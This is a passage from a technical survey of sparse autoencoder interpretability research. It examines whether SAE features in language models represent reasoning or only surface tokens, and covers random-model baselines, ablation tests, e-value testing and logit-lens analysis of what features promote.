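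These results support a token label and count against the label "reasoning". If a feature fires when we put " wait" into a recipe, then " wait" triggers it even in text that involves no reasoning.

### Looking for counterexamples

Some features did not respond to inserted tokens, so Ma and colleagues looked for other explanations. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the tokens and passages that activated a feature most strongly, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote two kinds of test passages. A passage of the first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half its maximum on the original passages. A passage of the second kind reworded a reasoning passage without changing its meaning, and counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The model had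 up to ten rounds to find three passages of each kind, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

The main experiments covered 248 features, and none was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature. The result was the same for another 117 features in Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma-2 models. Many features responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", or to formal academic wording such as "We are given". These patterns are broader than a single token but still concern how the text is written.

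None of the 365 features passed, but the standard was very high. A feature had to be active on reasoning, silent on other text that used the same phrases, and stable when the wording changed. The procedure also allowed up to ten attempts to find a few exceptions, which most SAE features have. For example, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, but few people would conclude that it is unrelated to the bridge. Ma and colleagues applied the procedure only to candidate reasoning features. The result would be easier to interpret if they had also tried it on features for simpler concepts and some had passed.

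They also amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B while the model answered test questions. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. In the abstract, they call the changes minimal, which doesn't fit the first two. But they added twice each feature's highest activation to whatever was already there, which may have disrupted the model, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

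### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for expecting features that track cue words. Suppose that the model's activity during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g ,$$

where v₁ is the direction for a cue such as "wait", which is the same every time. The vector g is everything else about the reasoning, and varies from passage to passage across k − 1 other directions. They assume that g is random with an average squared length of 1, and that the SAE already has one feature for each direction.

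An SAE with a penalty λ on its activations shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue, with coordinate a, keeps an activation of a − λ/2. The rest of the reasoning, with norm b, is spread over k − 1 directions, so each coordinate is typically about b/√(k − 1), which can easily fall below λ/2.

For example, suppose a = b = 1, so that the cue and the rest are equally strong, and the rest is spread over 400 directions. With λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 90% of its strength. The other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.05 and register only if they exceed 0.1. About 5% of them do, and the SAE retains about 1% of their combined squared length. We would find a clear feature for the cue and almost no trace of the reasoning, even though both contributed equally to the model's activity.

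The problem here is that reasoning takes many different forms, while the cue takes only one. This differs from feature absorption, where a narrow feature takes over part of a general one. The argument assumes that the forms of reasoning vary randomly, with no structure of their own. If some kinds of reasoning regularly used the same few directions, an SAE could learn features for them. Ma and colleagues describe their model as simplified and present it as a motivation for the experiments.

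They also caution against treating cue words and reasoning as opposites. People and language models express reasoning in words, so the two normally occur together, and a cue can be part of the reasoning itself. Their experiments don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many features. They found that a difference in activation between two kinds of text is not enough to show that a single feature represents reasoning.

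If a feature fires on " therefore", a count also can't show that it represents only the word. The feature might represent that the writer is drawing a conclusion, since " therefore" usually introduces one. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need examples of conclusions without " therefore" and of " therefore" without a conclusion, and a random sample of text contains few of the second kind.

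### How many features are about more than the surface?

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many features in a dictionary represent more than surface patterns. They randomly sampled 1,000 of the 65,536 features in an SAE for one layer of the language model Qwen3.5-9B. For each feature, they took ten strongly activating passages from different documents. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, was enough to explain them.

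By this standard, 17.2% of the features were high-level. With a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is a little over two percentage points. The remaining 82.8% include both token features and features with no recognisable pattern. The 17.2% may not all be monosemantic, since four of the ten passages could be about something else and the test ignores weak activations. The test would also exclude a feature for a concept that people nearly always express with the same phrase.

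Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE to reconstruct the model's activity averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than its activity at single tokens. With the same dictionary size and training text, 34.8% of the features were high-level, about twice the share in the single-token SAE. The share of surface features therefore depends partly on the SAE, as it did when Dooms and Wilhelm supplied each token's identity separately.

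They also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a line of reasoning gives up on one approach and tries another. Backtracking can occur without cue words such as "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and the word can appear without backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". For each SAE, they selected the best backtracking feature on one set of passages and tested it on others. When they removed the cue words but kept the backtracking, the feature from the SAE trained on averaged chunks still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%.

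This agrees with what Ma and colleagues found for ordinary SAEs, and suggests that features can depend less on cue words. But the better feature still missed a third of the reworded passages. Under Ma and colleagues' procedure, three strong misses and three false alarms would count against it, so it could easily fail to qualify as a genuine backtracking feature even though it detects far more than the word "wait".

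Token counts are less suitable for labelling features of whole chunks of text. Such a feature has one activation per chunk, so a two-by-two table can only count chunks, not token positions.

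## Whether the model has learned and uses the feature

Even if a feature passes every test so far, we may have learned little about the language model. Some unit might fire on " bank" even if training had taught the model nothing about the word. The feature might also be present in the model's activations without affecting its output. Token counts can't rule out either possibility, because both could produce the same two-by-two table.

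### Token features in an untrained model

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Before training, the embeddings are random, but every " bank" gets the same one. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. With 768 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, the embedding closest to that of " bank" would typically have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction. A unit that fires when the similarity exceeds 0.5 would therefore respond only to " bank". Each layer adds its output to its input, so part of the embedding survives into later layers.

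Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a more general argument. Suppose the activity is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strength of each concept, most of them zero, and D holds one direction per concept. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z plus new noise. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE could still look for z. Real layers are nonlinear, but in small experiments random nonlinear networks also seemed to preserve this structure, and perhaps to strengthen it.

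They then trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What differs from the trained model | Does a token always get the same embedding? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Original weights from before training | Yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Yes |
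| Re-randomised, except embeddings | As above, but with the trained input and output embeddings | Yes |
| Control | Trained weights, but fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding | No |

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features and then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap between trained and random versions of their one-layer model, so the scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

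Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over tokens. Like Takahashi and colleagues, they used entropy, but they calculated it only on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise this way, so the randomised models' features stayed closer to single tokens.

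An untrained model might have more single-token features than a trained one, so counting them is a poor way to measure success. Features that fire on both " bank" and " lender" are more likely to reflect something learned, because random embeddings give those words no special similarity. But random attention could still mix in enough of the surrounding words to produce a crude feature for financial text.

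Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised models and measuring how abstract features are. They don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on randomised ones. For token labels, one would run the whole labelling procedure on a randomised copy of the model and compare the number of features that pass. This would show how many token features to expect without training, but not which of the trained model's features were learned.

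### Random parts in the SAE

The SAE itself can also produce plausible features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by using a trained language model and randomising part of the SAE. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder weights at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above.

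On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of soft-frozen features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same design. The soft-frozen version also did about as well on a test of editing facts by changing features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't be used to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the measures and not a verdict on SAEs.

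The soft-frozen result is weaker than it sounds, because those directions are far from random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still aim each feature quite precisely. The fully frozen versions did worse. With one SAE design, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 85% for the normal SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen one.

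The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for token counts because the encoder determines where a feature fires. About 30% of its features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, so a feature can have a good label even when chance largely determined what it responds to.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Real features also occur together, which this dataset did not simulate.

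### Removing an enriched feature

To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers remove it and see what changes, which they call ablation. At each position they replace the activity x with

$$x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the output changes, the model was using something in that part of its activity.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did this for features that it had labelled by their most enriched next token. A feature labelled " bank" in this way tends to fire just before the word. From each of four layers in two Pythia models, the study took the 150 most enriched features. It then measured how much removing each one increased the model's loss when the next token was the label (ΔL_C) and when it was something else (ΔL_¬C):

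$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\,[\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}]}.$$

A feature passed if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on its label increased. Of the 405 features matched with an equally active control feature, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The pass rate for the matched features ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers.

Enrichment is clearly informative about what a feature does, but more than half of these features had no detectable specific effect, even though they were the most enriched in their SAEs. Some may have effects too small for the test to detect, and others may be redundant, so that similar features produce the same effect when one is removed.

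Guo and colleagues give a general reason why activation statistics can't settle this question. Ordinary text shows how a model's output varies among the states that text produces, but removing a feature can push the model into a state that no text produces. Two models could therefore agree on every passage in a corpus, so that no statistic from it could distinguish them, and still react differently when the feature is removed.

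They illustrate the gap with Gemma-2-9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first in their activation-based analysis barely changed this. Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although it changed the model's activity only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held more widely. The model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in activity, correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. A simple regression on the feature's activation was correct in 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, probably partly because the regression used only the last position and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

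### Removing single-token features

Cho and colleagues carried out a much larger ablation study, on features associated with one token. They selected features whose decoder directions pointed unusually clearly towards a single token's embedding, which made that token the target. They removed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and recorded the average change in the target's logit, the score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities:

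$$\Delta\text{logit} = z_{\text{ablated}}(t^*) - z_{\text{clean}}(t^*).$$

The control was to remove randomly chosen features of similar activation strength from the same SAE. Removing the single-token features lowered the target's logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all layers.

As in Kilgarriff's objection to chi-squared, statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect. For one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the effect was significant in all 26 layers, but the median change in the token's logit was −0.0024, which lowers its odds by about 0.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B the median was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. Across all models, removing the feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of numbers and 38% of function words, but only 13% of content nouns. The phrase "causally necessary" in the paper's title is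 a strong description of most of these effects.

The choice of target also partly determines the result. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to calculate the logits, so removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit directly. Cho and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing other features whose directions resembled the embedding about as closely. Removing the single-token features still had a larger effect in eight of nine layers. But close matches were rare, and the controls were usually much less similar to the embedding. In an early Llama layer, removing the controls produced a drop of 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.

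#### Depth and SAE family

Removing a feature lowered its target's logit more in later layers. For Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. A late feature has a shorter path to the output, so fewer layers can compensate for its loss. Some late features may also promote " bank" as the next word instead of responding to " bank", since in Gemma the two can't be told apart by their resemblance to the embedding.

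Early features showed the opposite pattern. Removing them disturbed the activity of later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late features did. But in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has, on average, about seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, which could account for much of the difference.

Cho and colleagues also compared SAE families. With LlamaScope, the target kept a similar rank among the tokens read from the layer's activity in 96% to 98% of cases after the removal. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, the figure was mostly between 62% and 71%. They concluded that LlamaScope features are redundant and that other features make up for the loss. But their full-depth LlamaScope tests used Llama models and the others used Gemma models, so the language model changed along with the SAE. Llama has separate input and output matrices,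 so removing a direction that resembles a token's input embedding may barely change the token's rank when we read the same layer through the output matrix, even if no other feature compensates.

The comparison of GemmaScope and BatchTopK is more informative, because both were available for Gemma-2-2B. Cho and colleagues matched features by token and layer, and counted how many later layers each removal significantly disturbed. They treated two features as agreeing if these counts differed by no more than two:

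| Type of token | Matched pairs | Different tokens | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 183 | 44 | 93% |
| Content words | 202 | 91 | 48% |
| Function words | 85 | 21 | 29% |

Cho and colleagues explain that tokens such as "operatorname", a command for typesetting mathematics, occur in such narrow settings that any SAE will represent them in much the same way. Function words are so common that several features can share them, and each SAE may divide them among its features differently. This is plausible, and it fits the hundred-odd features for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found in one dictionary. But Cho and colleagues didn't test it, and the 85 function-word pairs involve only 21 tokens. Their example of a function word is "al", which seems misclassified because its features have descriptions about the citation phrase "et al."

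A more controlled experiment kept the model, layer and dictionary size the same and changed only how many features could be active at once. Removing a single-token feature changed the target's logit by −0.152 on average in SAEs limited to 25 active features, but by only −0.036 in SAEs with 100. When fewer features are active, each one has to account for more of the model's activity, so the size of the effect depends on how the SAE divides up that activity as well as on how the model uses it.

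### Testing necessity with e-values

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* points out that ablation doesn't remove the multiple-testing problem. Each test also needs extra runs of the model, so researchers are tempted to stop as soon as the result looks convincing. If they check ordinary p-values repeatedly and stop at the first one below 0.05, they will get false positives much more than 5% of the time.

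Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses both problems with e-values. An e-value is like the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis, which here is that the model doesn't need the feature. Suppose removing an unnecessary feature is as likely to help the model on a prompt as to hurt it. We start with 1 unit of money, and on each prompt we bet half of what we have, at even odds, that the removal will hurt. Our money is multiplied by 1.5 if it does and halved if it doesn't.

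If the null hypothesis is true, the average factor is 1, so we can't expect to make a profit however long we play. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Eight correct bets in a row would take us to about 25.6, which is significant at the 5% level, and we may stop there or at any other time without weakening the guarantee. (Khera's test also compares runs with and without the feature, but this particular bet is only an illustration.)

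For K candidate features, Khera uses a version of Benjamini-Hochberg called e-BH. We sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

and accept the first k features. To see why this works, suppose that we accept R features. Each false one adds 1/R to the false share. It must have an e-value e of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. The average e-value of an unnecessary feature is at most 1, so each contributes at most α/K on average, and all K together contribute at most α. Averages add up in this way whether or not the tests are independent, so near-duplicate features don't invalidate the result.

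On artificial data with known answers, Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05, and it found features with larger effects more often. On GPT-2 Small, the method tested 89 candidates on the recipient-naming task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used. It accepted six, so each must have had an e-value of at least about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task.

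Model-X knockoffs, with an assumed normal distribution, found no features on the same data. Knockoffs don't test whether the model needs a feature, so this doesn't show that ablation is the better method. The other 83 candidates could still be necessary, since there may not have been enough evidence to accept them. Even a feature that the model doesn't need for naming the recipient could matter on other text.

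### The tokens a feature promotes

A feature often activates on one token and makes a different token more likely. Removing Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature, for example, mainly worsened the prediction of "s".

We can estimate what a feature promotes without running any text. When a feature is active, it adds a multiple of its decoder direction d_i to the model's activity. The model's last step multiplies that activity by a matrix W_U, the unembedding, to get one logit for each vocabulary token. Multiplying the decoder direction by the same matrix gives the feature's logit weights:

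$$w_i = W_U\, d_i .$$

The feature directly promotes tokens with large positive weights and suppresses those with large negative weights. This method, called the logit lens, ignores everything that later layers do with the feature, so it is least reliable in layers far from the output.

A list of the ten tokens a feature promotes most may miss a broad pattern. To find such patterns, *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) ranks GPT-2 Small's vocabulary by a feature's logit weights and tests whether a set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing" or words in capitals, is concentrated near one end of the ranking. The test comes from biology, where researchers rank genes by activity and look for known sets, such as the genes involved in insulin signalling.

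The test goes down the ranking and keeps a running sum, which rises at each token in the set and falls at every other token. In the simplest form of the test, the score is the sum's largest deviation from zero. Suppose three of ten tokens are in the set. The sum rises by 1/3 at each of the three and falls by 1/7 at each of the other seven. The score is 0.86 if the three tokens rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, but only 0.24 if they rank 2nd, 5th and 9th.

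Biologists also call this enrichment, but it differs from the enrichment ratio because it uses no corpus. Topic and repeated text therefore can't distort the count directly, and a rare token has the same weight as " the". The result does depend on having the right sets. The feature that scored highest on Bloom and Lin's verb sets promotes verbs ending in "-ing". The software that built the "-ing" set had included " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the feature did not promote, so the feature was more accurate than the list. Another feature appeared to promote both past participles and past-tense verbs, but many words belong to both sets.

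Bloom and Lin calculated no p-values or false discovery rates, and proposed no cutoff. They also looked only at the 5,000 features with the most lopsided logit weights in one layer, so at this stage the test is a way of finding candidates.

For two of those candidates, the tokens that activate the feature differ from the tokens it promotes. Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names, and it also promotes titles such as "Mr" and suppresses words related to women. But it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". A token count might label it a punctuation feature, while its output suggests male names, and both labels would omit the pronoun, which seems to matter. Feature 18206 promotes girls' names and fires most strongly on the second piece of a female name that the tokeniser has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". The token "ole" alone does not activate it, so the label "ole", which a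 token count might produce, would poorly describe both when the feature fires and what it does.

### Reading both sides from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) bases its method on this division. It treats a feature as a pair of directions, one from the encoder and one from the decoder. Comparing the encoder direction with the model's input embeddings gives a list of tokens likely to activate the feature, and the logit weights give a list of tokens the feature promotes.

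They counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In the two Gemma models they studied, about a quarter of the features had coherent output lists. The share was highest in the early and late layers. The input lists followed the same pattern, as we would expect, because these models use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens.

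In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, the two lists differed. Coherent input lists were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Coherent output lists were almost absent at first and rose to over 50% of features in the last layer. Early features seem to detect tokens and late ones to predict them. The percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of a chosen layer, but the pattern across layers, especially for the output lists, stayed much the same when they changed the cutoffs.

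A feature in a late layer could fire on a single token even if its input list isn't coherent, because activations in late layers no longer look much like the input embeddings. Counting the tokens it fires on would reveal this when inspecting its weights would not.

Liu and Deng also removed features with coherent lists and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features active at the same position. These effects are far larger than most of those Cho and colleagues found, partly because Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly. Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where the feature was active, including those where it was only weakly active and removing it can have very little effect.

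Some features act mainly through attention, without promoting any recognisable token. Attention lets each position in a transformer draw information from earlier ones, and a feature can change which positions its own position attends to or how much attention it attracts. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features specialised for either role in the next layer. Removing features that guide where a position attends changed its attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature, again on the prompts that activated them most. For features that attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. In Gemma, features without coherent token lists tended to have stronger links to attention, so a search for token features would miss many of the features that direct information between positions.
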